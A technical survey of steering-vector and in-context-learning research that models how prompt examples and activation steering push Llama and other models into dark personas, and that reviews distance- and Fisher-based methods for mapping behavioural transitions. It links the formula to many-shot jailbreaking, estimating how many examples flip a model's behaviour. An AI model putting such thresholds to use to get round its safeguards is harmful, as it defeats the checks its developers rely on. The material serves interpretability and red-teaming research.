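Bigelow and colleagues made a map using only one steering vector. They varied its strength along one axis and the number of worked examples in the prompt along the other. Both steering and examples can turn a model towards a persona, such as that of a psychopath. A formula with four fitted numbers predicts most of the map, including the position of the border between where the model adopts the persona and where it doesn't.

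### Evidence and prior odds

In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Bigelow and colleagues describe it with Bayes' rule. Let c be the target persona, c' any other behaviour and x the prompt. Then

p(c|x) / p(c'|x) = [p(c) / p(c')] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c')].

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, before any examples. The second measures how much better the persona explains the examples than the alternative does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, examples supply evidence and steering shifts the prior.

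Suppose the prompt contains N questions, all answered as the persona would answer them. Every answer counts against c', so the evidence should grow in proportion to N. In practice, later examples add less than early ones. If the nth example adds about A n^(−α), the total after N examples is about

A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α) = γ N^(1−α).

For steering, they use the same rule as the toy log-odds map, in which a push adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt. The complete model is

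L = a m + b + γ N^(1−α).

- L is the log-odds of the answer that matches the persona, so its probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).
- m is the steering coefficient, and a is the gain in log-odds per unit of m.
- b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples.
- N is the number of examples, γ sets how much evidence they supply, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra examples lose their value.

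(One intermediate formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which must be a slip, because it would make the persona less likely as examples accumulate.)

Bigelow and colleagues added the discount on later examples because earlier studies had found that models learn from long prompts at this slowing rate, not because it follows from Bayes' rule. An ordinary logistic regression on m and N^(1−α) would have the same form, so a good fit is better evidence that the effects of steering and context length add together than that the model performs Bayesian inference.

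### The crossover point

The persona and its alternative are equally likely when L = 0. Rearranging gives γ N^(1−α) = −(a m + b), so the crossover is at

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If a m + b is already positive, the persona is the likelier behaviour without any examples.

In an invented example with a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover is N* = (6 − 2m)². The table shows the probability of the persona's answer.

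| Steering | N = 0 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 36 | N = 64 | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| m = 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 16 |
| m = 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 36 |
| m = −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 64 |

The first unit of positive steering lowers the number of examples needed in the prompt by 20, and the second lowers it by another 12. One unit of negative steering raises it by 28. The border is therefore curved on a map of steering strength m against number of examples N, even though the two effects are exactly additive. Plotting m against √N would straighten it.

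### Why a smooth change looks sudden

In the unsteered row, the first 16 examples raise L from −6 to −2, which raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.12. The next 48 raise L by the same amount, from −2 to 2, but raise the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. An experimenter who stopped at 16 examples would see mostly the usual behaviour, with little sign that the model was two thirds of the way to the crossover in log-odds. Steering has the same effect near the border. At N = 16, two units raise the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. If the model always gives its most probable answer instead of sampling, the reply switches all at once at N*.

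Bigelow and colleagues call the regions on either side of the border "phases" and the map a "phase diagram", after the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure. But their formula is continuous, and how steep the border looks depends on whether the axis for the number of examples is linear or logarithmic. Raising m from 0 to 2 seems to sharpen the transition on a linear axis, where the probability at the crossover rises by 0.06 per example instead of 0.02, but to soften it on a logarithmic axis, where the probability rises by 0.17 per doubling instead of 0.52.

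The formula is of practical interest for many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a long prompt with examples of behaviour the model normally avoids. If it holds, a developer could estimate how many examples would change the model's behaviour, and how much a given amount of steering would raise or lower that number.

### Personas, prompts and vectors

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five persona datasets from Anthropic, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The answer matching the persona was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the rest, so a general tendency to say "Yes" would not count as adopting the persona.

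The steering vector was a difference of means, computed from single questions with the two possible answers attached. In a smaller run with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, steering worked best at layer 12 of Llama. The full grid had 33 coefficients from −10 to 10, spaced 0.1 apart between −1 and 1, and 25 context lengths from 0 to 128 examples. Each cell is the probability of the persona's answer averaged over 100 random prompts, for a total of 82,500 prompts per model and persona.

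The maps had an area of ordinary answers and an area of persona answers, with a sloping border between them. Positive steering made the model switch to persona answers at shorter prompt lengths, and negative steering made it switch at longer ones. The narcissism persona responded less to small amounts of steering than the other personas and needed more examples. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples.

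They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona, by minimising the mismatch (cross-entropy) between the predicted probabilities and the cell averages. Each fit used 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering coefficients and 25 prompt lengths. Many cells with long prompts had probabilities close to 1, so they weighted the cells to keep these from dominating the fit.

The table gives the correlations between predictions and measurements. The last three rows have no crossover correlations because the paper reports only whole-map figures for those tests.

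| Test | Whole map | Crossover N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| A persona that the model already favours (openness) | 0.87 | – |
| Sentiment task with switched labels | 0.96 | – |

### What the correlation of 0.97 tests

Bigelow and colleagues made the predictions for points held out from the fit. They divided the 29 coefficients into ten groups of neighbours, nine with three each and one with two. They fitted the formula to nine groups, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group.

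This is a fair test of whether four numbers can describe a whole map, but most of it is interpolation. For example, the fit could use the results at coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 to predict the map at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The test held out no persona or model, so the formula can't predict where the border will fall for a new one without new measurements.

A high correlation is also easy to get when crossovers fall as steering rises. In the invented case, the crossovers for m = −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 64, 36, 16 and 4. A straight line has the wrong shape for these values, but its predictions still correlate with them at 0.98. The average error in N* would better measure how well the formula locates the border.

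A stricter test of additivity would fit the formula only to the unsteered row and the column with no examples. Those two edges determine all four numbers, so the formula's values for the rest of the map would be predictions. Another test would add a term proportional to m N^(1−α), to let steering change how much each example counts. The paper doesn't report either test.

The choice of personas also helped the formula fit. Bigelow and colleagues selected behaviours that were initially unlikely, that they expected steering to affect, and that the model would show almost every time after seeing at most 128 examples. Steering had no clear effect on some other models, including Phi-4-mini-instruct.

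### Where linear steering stops

The S-shaped response held for coefficients between −3 and 3 on the three darker personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. (The narrower range contains only 23 of the coefficients, or 575 cells, but the paper reports 725 fitted averages for every dataset.) At greater strengths, the probability drifted towards chance (0.5), even in prompts with very many examples, where the formula predicts almost 1. The full map therefore has another boundary, missing from the formula, beyond which orderly steering breaks down.

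Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that additivity must eventually fail as the steering strength grows. The added vector becomes much larger than the rest of the residual stream. Because the model rescales the stream before calculating its logits, the logits approach fixed values that depend on the vector and not on the prompt. Adding examples to the prompt then makes no difference. This may also explain why the probability approaches 0.5. A model that answered "Yes" to everything would match the persona on half the questions, so an average of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is undecided on any of them.

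Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide independent support for the S-shape at moderate strengths. They had a judge model check 32 completions of each of 12 prompts for the steered concept. The concept's frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in cases where punctuation became the most probable output.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tested the linear rule on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at the same layers and with a psychopathy dataset among their tasks. They measured two quantities from a matched pair of answers, one that shows the concept (A+) and one that shows its opposite (A−):

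preference = log [P(A+) / P(A−)]

utility = log [(P(A+) + P(A−)) / (1 − P(A+) − P(A−))].

Preference rose roughly linearly at small steering strengths, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero steering and fell as steering got stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues found much the same curves when they trained small changes to the model's weights and scaled those up or down, so the limited linear range isn't unique to steering vectors.

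A phase diagram that compares only two answers can hide how rarely the model gives either one. Suppose strong steering leaves "Yes" with a probability of 0.02 and "No" with 0.01. The diagram would give "Yes" a share of 67%, although the model would answer with something else 97% of the time. Plotting utility over the same grid would show this. Utility is a harsher measure for longer answers, because any good reply other than the two chosen ones counts as a failure.

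The context term also has limits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number of examples from 0 to 16. For broad targets, a few examples gave most of the benefit. For narrow ones, further examples helped less and sometimes made the results worse, which γ N^(1−α) cannot capture because it can only rise. The authors suggest that extra examples introduce incidental details for the model to copy. A model answering yes-or-no questions has little room to copy such details.

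### One border for many prompts

In the formula, steering adds the same amount, a m, to the log-odds of every prompt. However, Braun found that steering's effect varied between questions in datasets from the same collection. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages over prompts better than raw data, so the model's output on a particular prompt may change well before or after N*.

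Averaging over prompts can also make the fitted a and γ understate how strongly steering and examples act on a single prompt. If L varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, the average curve would be roughly half as steep as the curve for any one prompt.

Bigelow and colleagues also made steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. Adding one example sharply reduced the vector's cosine similarity to the original. After they rescaled the vectors to equal length, those made with examples had a weaker effect than the original. The effects of examples and steering on an answer's log-odds can therefore add up without the two moving the activation in the same direction.

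### Steering one of six emotions

The formula covers only two competing concepts, the persona and everything else. The sentiment task had three labels but only two competing ways of using them, the normal one and the switched one, so it doesn't test three competing concepts.

Suppose instead that sadness, anger and happiness share a total probability of 1, split 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If steering doubles the weight of sadness and leaves the other weights unchanged, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. Anger and happiness both fall, but the ratio between them stays the same.

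In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern, in which steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards sadness lowered its happiness ratings but raised its anger ratings. They gave the model short stories and, after each sentence, asked how strongly each of six emotions applied to the story so far, on a scale from 0 to 10. They scored each emotion as the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when a boy fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued some trapped creatures. Sadness and anger can both rise under steering because the model rates each emotion separately, so the ratings need not add up to a fixed total.

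This spillover partly followed how similar the emotions were in the model's ratings. The team reduced the six ratings to a two-dimensional map. Distances between emotions on this map correlated at 0.93 with distances from human judgements of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. Happiness and surprise formed one group, and sadness, anger, fear and disgust formed the other. Steering towards one emotion mainly raised the others in its group.

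Across pairs of concepts, closeness on the map correlated with how much steering with one concept affected the other, at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for six story genres. For six arbitrary concepts, the map did not predict this effect. Even a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The correlations also probably include each concept's effect on itself, at a distance of zero, and excluding these self-pairs would probably lower them. The reported p-value of 0.01 for genres suggests they were included, because it fits 36 pairs better than the 30 that remain without them.

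The spillover could come from the steering vector, since sad stories may also contain anger. Difference-of-means vectors affected other concepts less than vectors from linear probes (simple models trained to predict the ratings from activations), but their largest effect on the target concept was also smaller. Steering with a probe's vector at one layer had almost no effect on the ratings, because later layers removed the change within a few steps. Steering worked when Bigelow and colleagues applied the vector to several neighbouring layers.

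To allow for spillover, the belief formula would need an equation for each tracked concept. With two steering vectors, the steering part for concept i would be

a(i,1) m1 + a(i,2) m2,

where a(i,j) is the effect of vector j on concept i. If the sadness vector raises anger by 0.8 per unit and the anger vector raises it by 2, one unit of each raises anger by 2.8, and the border for anger slants across the map. The story experiments steered towards one concept at a time, so they don't show whether such effects add up when two emotion vectors act together.

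## Finding transitions by comparing output distributions

The persona map and the emotion ratings both depend on behaviours the experimenters chose in advance. If steering also made the model switch languages or stop answering questions, a map of persona answers might not show it. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that doesn't need a chosen behaviour. It compares the whole range of texts a model might write at one setting with the range at neighbouring settings, and marks where they differ most.

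They adapted the method from physics and tested it by varying the sampling temperature, the amount of training and a number in the prompt, but not steering strength. No published study seems to have run the detector on a grid of steering coefficients, though it needs little change to work there.

### Scoring a gap between settings

Let T be the setting that varies and P(x|T) the probability that the model writes text x at that setting. The experimenter chooses evenly spaced values of T. For each gap between neighbouring values, the detector averages P(x|T) over the L values to the left to get p(x), and over the L values to the right to get q(x), then calculates a statistical distance between p and q. A gap where this distance is larger than at the gaps around it marks a transition.

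Arnold and colleagues used three distances. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

which is 0 if the two sides are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. Someone who saw a single text and had to guess which side it came from could be right at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both sides with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m).

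It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. For the linear dissimilarity, the detector calculates the probability that each text came from its true side, doubles it, subtracts 1 and averages the results. This simplifies to

½ Σ (p − q)² / (p + q),

which again runs from 0 to 1. Arnold and colleagues mostly used this distance, as a compromise between sensitivity and numerical stability.

Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so the detector estimates these sums from samples. The model generates texts at each setting, and the experimenter calculates each text's probability at every setting in the two windows. This probability is exactly the product of the model's next-token probabilities, so the comparison works even if no text appears twice. If two settings behave identically, every text is equally likely to have come from either, and the linear dissimilarity is exactly 0 however few samples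 there are.

The same calculation works for steering, with T as the coefficient. The experimenter runs each reply through the model again with a different coefficient and records the probability the model gives it. For the grid of 441 cells and 42,336 replies described earlier, scoring every reply at the coefficients of each neighbouring cell would take about 161,000 extra passes. Each pass processes a whole reply at once, so it takes much less time than generating the reply.

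### Distances along the toy map

Along the row of the toy map where c2 = 0, the probability of behaviour B is 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98 as c1 goes from 0 to 4. With L = 1, the distances between neighbours are:

| Step in c1 | Change in log-odds | TV | JS | Linear dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
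| 3 to 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0 to 4, with no cells between | 8 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

All three distances peak around the border at c1 = 2, even though the log-odds change at a constant rate. A peak is therefore no better evidence of a switch inside the model than a sharp border on a map of probabilities.

Distances between output distributions also aren't shares of a change in log-odds. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, gives this warning about its own score, which is based on JS divergence. Replacing one activation with its value from another context moved the output towards that context's distribution by only 0.001 to 0.017 on this score, but 0.017 doesn't mean that the output moved 1.7% of the distance in log-odds.

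In the last row of the table, an experimenter who sampled only the two ends would find a distance of 0.96, almost the maximum, and might wrongly conclude that the model switches abruptly.

### A number in the prompt

Arnold and colleagues began with a case where they knew where the transition should be. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different whole numbers for T, and sampled 10,280 outputs of ten tokens for each number. All three distances had a clear peak around 42 and were fairly flat elsewhere. The JS peak was the narrowest and the TV peak the broadest.

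Arnold and colleagues also found a peak at 42 for a chat-tuned version of Llama 3, but not for the base models they tested (Llama 3, Mistral and several sizes of Pythia). They conclude that the tuned models seem able to order whole numbers and the base models can't. But the detector doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a model that always gave the wrong answer would have the same peak. A base model might also have a flat curve because it continues the text instead of answering the question.

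When the prompt was just the number, every Pythia model had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is Pythia's tokenizer, which uses one token for numbers just below 2021 and two for numbers from 2021 upwards. Llama and Mistral tokenize numbers by rules that don't depend on how common a number is, and they had no peak there. The Mistral models and the base Llama had a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024, perhaps because their training data ended around then.

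The tokenizer peak is a real change in output, but it isn't evidence of how the model understands dates. On a steering map the prompt stays the same, so this artefact can't occur. Other uninteresting causes can still produce a peak, and the detector doesn't distinguish them from a change in behaviour.

### Temperature and training

A language model divides its logits by the temperature before applying the softmax. Near 0, the model almost always chooses the most probable token, and at very high temperatures it chooses among all tokens almost equally. For one prompt in the smallest Pythia model, the linear dissimilarity with L = 5 had peaks at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Arnold and colleagues describe the three temperature ranges separated by these peaks as frozen, sensible and random.

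As a separate check, they measured how fast the text's average negative log-probability, computed at a temperature of 1, changed with the sampling temperature. This rate corresponds to heat capacity in physics, and its extremes lay close to the two peaks. But a peak at a very low temperature can arise just because the two most probable tokens have nearly equal logits. If their logits differ by 0.05, their probabilities change fastest at a temperature of about 0.02.

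The peak at 0.5 may also be a gradual crossover. Arnold and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple model that samples words by their overall frequency and ignores context. The transition temperatures depended strongly on the prompt. Many prompts had a transition near 1, one far below 1, or both.

The training experiment shows the effect of the window size, L. Arnold and colleagues compared versions of a Pythia model saved every 1,000 training steps. With L = 1 and very short prompts, there were peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed sharply in a single saved version and then returned to nearly what it was before, so the peaks did not mark lasting changes in behaviour. They confirmed this by comparing the versions on either side of each outlier. Using L = 6 averaged out the outliers.

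Suppose a behaviour has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 in five neighbouring cells. With L = 1, the TV distance is 0.6 on both sides of the odd cell. With L = 2, it falls to 0.3. For a lasting change, the score rises with L instead. In the toy map with steps of 0.2, the score at the border rises from 0.10 with L = 1 to 0.43 with L = 5. However, a wide window can merge two nearby borders, and it leaves the gaps closest to the edges of the grid without a score.

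### From a row to a grid

For a grid with several settings, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping out phase diagrams with generative classifiers*, split the neighbourhood of each cell along every axis in turn. They calculated a TV distance for each split and combined them:

score = √(TV1² + TV2² + ...).

In the toy map, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises the probability of B from 0.27 to 0.73, and moving from (1, 1) to (1, 2) raises it to 0.50. The distances are 0.46 and 0.23, so the score at (1, 1) is 0.52. The score at the unsteered corner is 0.11.

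The score was tested on models of physical systems, including a magnet whose atoms interact with different strengths horizontally and vertically. On a 60 × 60 grid of combinations of the two strengths, with 100,000 samples in each cell, the score reproduced the known borders between five phases. An alternative method that needed examples of each phase in advance reproduced the borders only roughly, and its result depended on the examples chosen. This supports using a general detector even when the experimenter has some idea which behaviours to expect.

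The closest existing work on steering is the language map of Finlayson and colleagues, which covers two steering directions but measures changes in internal activations rather than in outputs.

### The Fisher information matrix

The combined score measures how fast the output changes but not in which direction. Two steering vectors might each have a strong effect, yet their effects might cancel when the experimenter raises one coefficient and lowers the other. The Fisher information matrix accounts for this cancellation.

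Write z for the vector of logits, p for the next-token probabilities and k for a particular token. By the softmax formula,

ln p_k = z_k − ln Σ e^(z_m),

where the sum runs over all tokens m. Differentiating with respect to the coefficient c_i gives

d ln p_k / dc_i = dz_k/dc_i − Σ p_m dz_m/dc_i.

This is how much faster token k's logit rises than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. To get the Fisher information for coefficients i and j, multiply the two rates for each token and average over tokens:

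F_ij = Σ p_k (d ln p_k/dc_i)(d ln p_k/dc_j) = (dz/dc_i)ᵀ (diag p − p pᵀ) (dz/dc_j).

Here diag p is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and p pᵀ contains the products of every pair of probabilities. F_ij is therefore the covariance, across tokens, of the logits' responses to the two coefficients. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it adds nothing to F_ij.

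For a small step (dc1, dc2), the KL divergence between the outputs before and after is approximately

½ (F11 dc1² + 2 F12 dc1 dc2 + F22 dc2²).

The linear dissimilarity is approximately half of this and the JS divergence a quarter, so on a fine grid all three peak in the same places. TV behaves differently because it shrinks in proportion to the step, not to its square. *Machine learning phase transitions* (Arnold, Lörch and colleagues, 2023) proves that when one setting changes by a small step, TV is at most half the step times the square root of the Fisher information.

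A matrix for two coefficients has two perpendicular eigenvectors, each a direction on the steering map with its own eigenvalue. The output changes fastest along the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue and slowest along the other. If both eigenvalues are small, the cell lies in a stable region. If both are large, steering in any direction changes the output quickly, as it might where three behaviours meet.

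In the toy map, F is p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). On the border, its eigenvalues are 1.25 and 0. The eigenvector for 1.25 is (2, 1), which points straight across the border, and the eigenvector for 0 is (1, −2), which points along it. At the unsteered corner, the larger eigenvalue is only 0.09. With just two possible outputs, one eigenvalue is always zero, so the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, is zero everywhere and a map of it would not show the border. A heat map of the larger eigenvalue does show the border, and short lines can mark the eigenvector's direction.

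The eigenvectors depend on the units of the coefficients, so the steering vectors should have comparable lengths. With many prompts, the experimenter should calculate a matrix for each prompt and then average them, because averaging the probabilities first would blur the borders.

The Fisher information of a whole reply is the sum of each token's expected contribution. If every token contributed equally, the square root of the information would be 16 times as large for a 256-token reply as for a single token. Long replies can therefore make neighbouring cells easy to tell apart everywhere on the map, with TV close to 1 throughout. Scoring only the first few tokens of each reply keeps the borders visible.

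### Fisher geometry among the activations

Every steering map is a flat slice through activation space, and the Fisher matrix for its coefficients is a slice of a larger matrix. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the larger one for any small change δh to an activation:

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀ G δh, with G = Jᵀ H J.

J is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the steered one, and H is the Fisher information of the softmax at the final activation. Substituting δh = dc1 v1 + dc2 v2 gives F_ij = v_iᵀ G v_j. Wang and colleagues' measurements of G show what a map over a grid of coefficients would look like near an unsteered activation, although they didn't make such a map.

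G is very uneven. If all directions affected the output equally, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix. In GPT-2 Small, it differed from the closest such multiple by more than 97% at every layer tested, and its eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude over the first few hundred directions. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective number of directions at early and middle layers was below about eight out of 4,096, or 0.2%. The calculation for those two models kept only 50 directions, which capped the result at 1.2%.

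This unevenness supports Luo and colleagues' decision to match random directions by effect as well as length. It also means that a map may look flat along one axis only because the later layers hardly respond to that vector's direction.

Wang and colleagues also used G to choose steering directions that would change a verb's form, such as from "run" to "runs", while changing the probabilities of unrelated tokens as little as possible. Replacing G with the identity matrix increased the unwanted change by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama and 2.45 in Qwen. The difference was not significant at the deepest layers of the two larger models. This is good evidence that G measures something useful at early and middle layers, though only for three kinds of verb ending. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) had already argued in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that information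 geometry is the natural geometry for representations that define softmax probabilities, and had used it to steer.

The sensitive directions may differ between prompts. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how the loss on a target token curves as the steering vector changes. The main part of this curvature has the same form as G. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the most sensitive direction had between 50 and 3,727 times the curvature of the least sensitive one they estimated. They argue that the effects of sensitive directions vary erratically between prompts because they depend on the later layers and not on the concept. An average Fisher map should therefore come with a measure of how much the maps for individual prompts differ.

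### Estimating the matrix from samples

*ClassiFIM* (Kasatkin, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2024) estimates the Fisher matrix from samples alone. This is useful when an experimenter has saved replies but no probabilities, or wants to analyse a judge's labels. The method trains a neural network to predict which of two settings produced a sample. The network must compute the log-odds of its prediction as the dot product of the difference between the settings and a learned vector l. The average of l_i l_j over the samples in a cell then estimates F_ij.

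Most of the tests used physical models on 64 × 64 grids, with about 126 training samples per cell. The method located borders about as well as two earlier methods, and which of the three was best depended on the system. For the test closest to language models, Kasatkin and colleagues trained a small image classifier for each of 4,096 combinations of two training settings. The Fisher map had a border in one corner where accuracy didn't change. The border was probably real, because the average uncertainty of the networks' predictions did change there.

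The same map had many sharp peaks in other areas, which Kasatkin and colleagues could not interpret with confidence. These peaks are harder to interpret because each cell has only one network, so chance differences between two training runs can look like an effect of the settings. Steering avoids this problem because every cell uses the same trained model. But a text classifier would also need training, and one that memorises its examples becomes overconfident and inflates the estimates.

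Peaks in Fisher information are not always reliable signs of a transition in physics either. *Detecting Quantum and Classical Phase Transitions via Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Kasatkin, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2024) describes using these peaks to find transitions without choosing a quantity to monitor, but notes some exceptions, including one type of transition for which the peak appears away from the true critical point.

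### Checking a peak

Refining the grid shows whether a change is smooth or a jump. The table compares the toy map with an invented model that switches from 0.02 to 0.98 at a single point.

| Step in c1 | Largest TV in the toy map | Per unit of c1 | Largest TV with a true jump | Per unit of c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
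| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 4.80 |

At the coarsest spacing, the change in the toy map looks the same as a true jump. As the steps shrink, the distance in the toy map shrinks with them and the rate settles near 0.5, while the true jump stays the same size. Only the region around a suspected border needs the finer steps. When refining the grid, an experimenter should keep the width of the window fixed in units of the coefficient, which means increasing L as the steps get smaller. Repeating the analysis with several widths also helps, because a peak that disappears when the window widens may be a single odd cell or a pair of borders that cancel.

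Sampling error inflates distances calculated from counts of labelled replies, because a distance can't be negative. If a behaviour has probability 0.5 in two identical cells, they will appear 0.16 apart on average with 12 samples each, and 0.06 apart with 96. The experimenter can estimate this noise level by pooling the replies from two neighbouring cells, dividing them at random and measuring the distance again. Arnold and colleagues instead estimated their errors by repeating the calculation on separate batches of outputs.

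The remaining check is whether the peak reflects a change in behaviour or only in wording. If a model refuses with "I can't help" in one cell and "I'm sorry, but" in the next, the TV distance between the texts could be close to 1, even though the model refuses in both. Labelling each reply as a refusal or an answer and comparing the labels would give a distance of 0. The data-processing inequality guarantees that the distance between labels never exceeds the distance between texts if the labeller sees only the text. A peak in both maps indicates that the labelled behaviour changed, while a peak only in the text map indicates a change in wording or in a behaviour that the labels don't cover. Reading replies from both sides of the border is the simplest way to tell which.

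Labels can also be wrong. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards the concept "evil", the judge counted outputs with loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A map based on these labels would have shown evil outputs starting at a lower steering strength than they really did.

A breakdown into repetition or nonsense can produce a higher peak than any change in behaviour, because broken text shares almost nothing with normal replies. If a coherence map shows a breakdown near the peak, the experimenter can recalculate the distances using only the coherent replies and report how many remain in each cell. If the peak is still there and most replies on both sides of it are coherent, breakdown probably did not cause it.

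## A fine map of steering strength against temperature

Refining a grid near a border takes a lot of computation when every cell needs many sampled replies. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the sampling and drew a map with 512 × 512 cells. Its axes are temperature and the strength of a single steering vector, so it doesn't show how two vectors combine. The model runs in a loop where an average over all possible next tokens becomes its next input, so the map doesn't show ordinary text generation either.

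### The soft-token loop

*Soft Thinking* (2025) introduces a method that feeds the model an average of the input vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each step, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the vector for one sampled token. This is meant to let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. If "it" has a probability of 0.6 and "there" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "it" plus 0.4 times the vector for "there". Jones calls such an average a soft token.

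Soft Thinking adds each soft token to a growing context. Jones instead kept the prompt fixed and let each soft token replace the one before it. The current soft token x is then the whole state of the loop, and one step is

F(x) = p1 e1 + p2 e2 + ..., with p = softmax(z(x)/T).

Here z(x) is the vector of logits, T is the temperature and each e is the input vector of one token. In the main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, x has 896 numbers and the sum has 151,936 terms. Jones read the loop as text by taking the most probable token at each step. As T approaches 0, that token gets nearly all the weight, and the loop becomes greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token) with only the previous token as input.

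The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones, scaled to the average activation length. Jones added α times this vector after layer 12 of 24, at every position including the prompt. On the main map, α runs from 0.0625 to 0.0775, which is 1.5 to 1.8 times the natural difference between the two groups of sentences. All temperatures are between 0.68 and 0.91.

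### Telling a repeating loop from chaos

Every cell of the main map starts from the same state, the newline that opens the model's reply. Jones ran the loop for 300 steps to let it settle, then used the next 300 to look for a period and estimate a Lyapunov exponent.

The period is the smallest number of steps, up to 32, after which the state returns almost exactly to an earlier value. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. To estimate it, Jones placed a copy of the state 10⁻⁶ away, measured the gap after one step, reset the gap to 10⁻⁶ and repeated:

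λ = average of ln(gap after one step / 10⁻⁶).

If λ is 0.1, a small gap grows by about 10.5% per step and becomes ten times as large in 23 steps. If λ is negative, the two states converge.

A cell counts as chaotic if λ is above 0.001 and the search finds no period. On the main map, 78,868 of the 262,144 cells (30.1%) were chaotic. Another 4.4% had neither a detected period nor a λ above 0.001, and the rest settled into repeating loops. Raising the λ cut-off to 0.05 lowers the chaotic share only slightly, to 28.0%.

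The length of the run matters more, because a loop can take a long time to settle into repetition. Jones ran 192 random cells labelled chaotic for 100,000 steps, and 143 of them (74%) still hadn't settled. If the sample is representative, about 22% of the main map stays chaotic for that long. In a sample from a wider, coarser map, 176 of 192 cells stayed chaotic that long. All 192 periodic labels that Jones rechecked with longer runs were correct.

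A map coloured by text would have missed some of the chaos. With a different steering vector, Jones found 182 chaotic cells along one line of temperatures. In 65 of them, the most probable tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps, while the state moved chaotically and the margins between those tokens and the others kept changing.

### Borders from derivatives

Jones also calculated where the borders lie instead of relying on colour changes between cells. The calculation uses the derivative of the loop, a matrix that gives the change in F(x) for any small change in x.

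A model with only two tokens shows the idea. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, describes a mixture of tokens A and B by a number u, which is 1 for pure A, −1 for pure B and 0 for an even mixture. If neither token has an overall advantage, one step of feedback gives

u' = tanh(Lu/2),

where L measures how differently A and B affect the prediction of what comes next. Near u = 0, each step multiplies u by L/2. With L = 1, a small majority of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05 and then to 0.025. With L = 4, it grows to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64, and eventually settles at 0.96. The behaviour changes at L = 2, where the multiplier L/2 equals 1. Temperature divides L, so a mixture with L = 3 at a temperature of 1 crosses this border at a temperature of 1.5.

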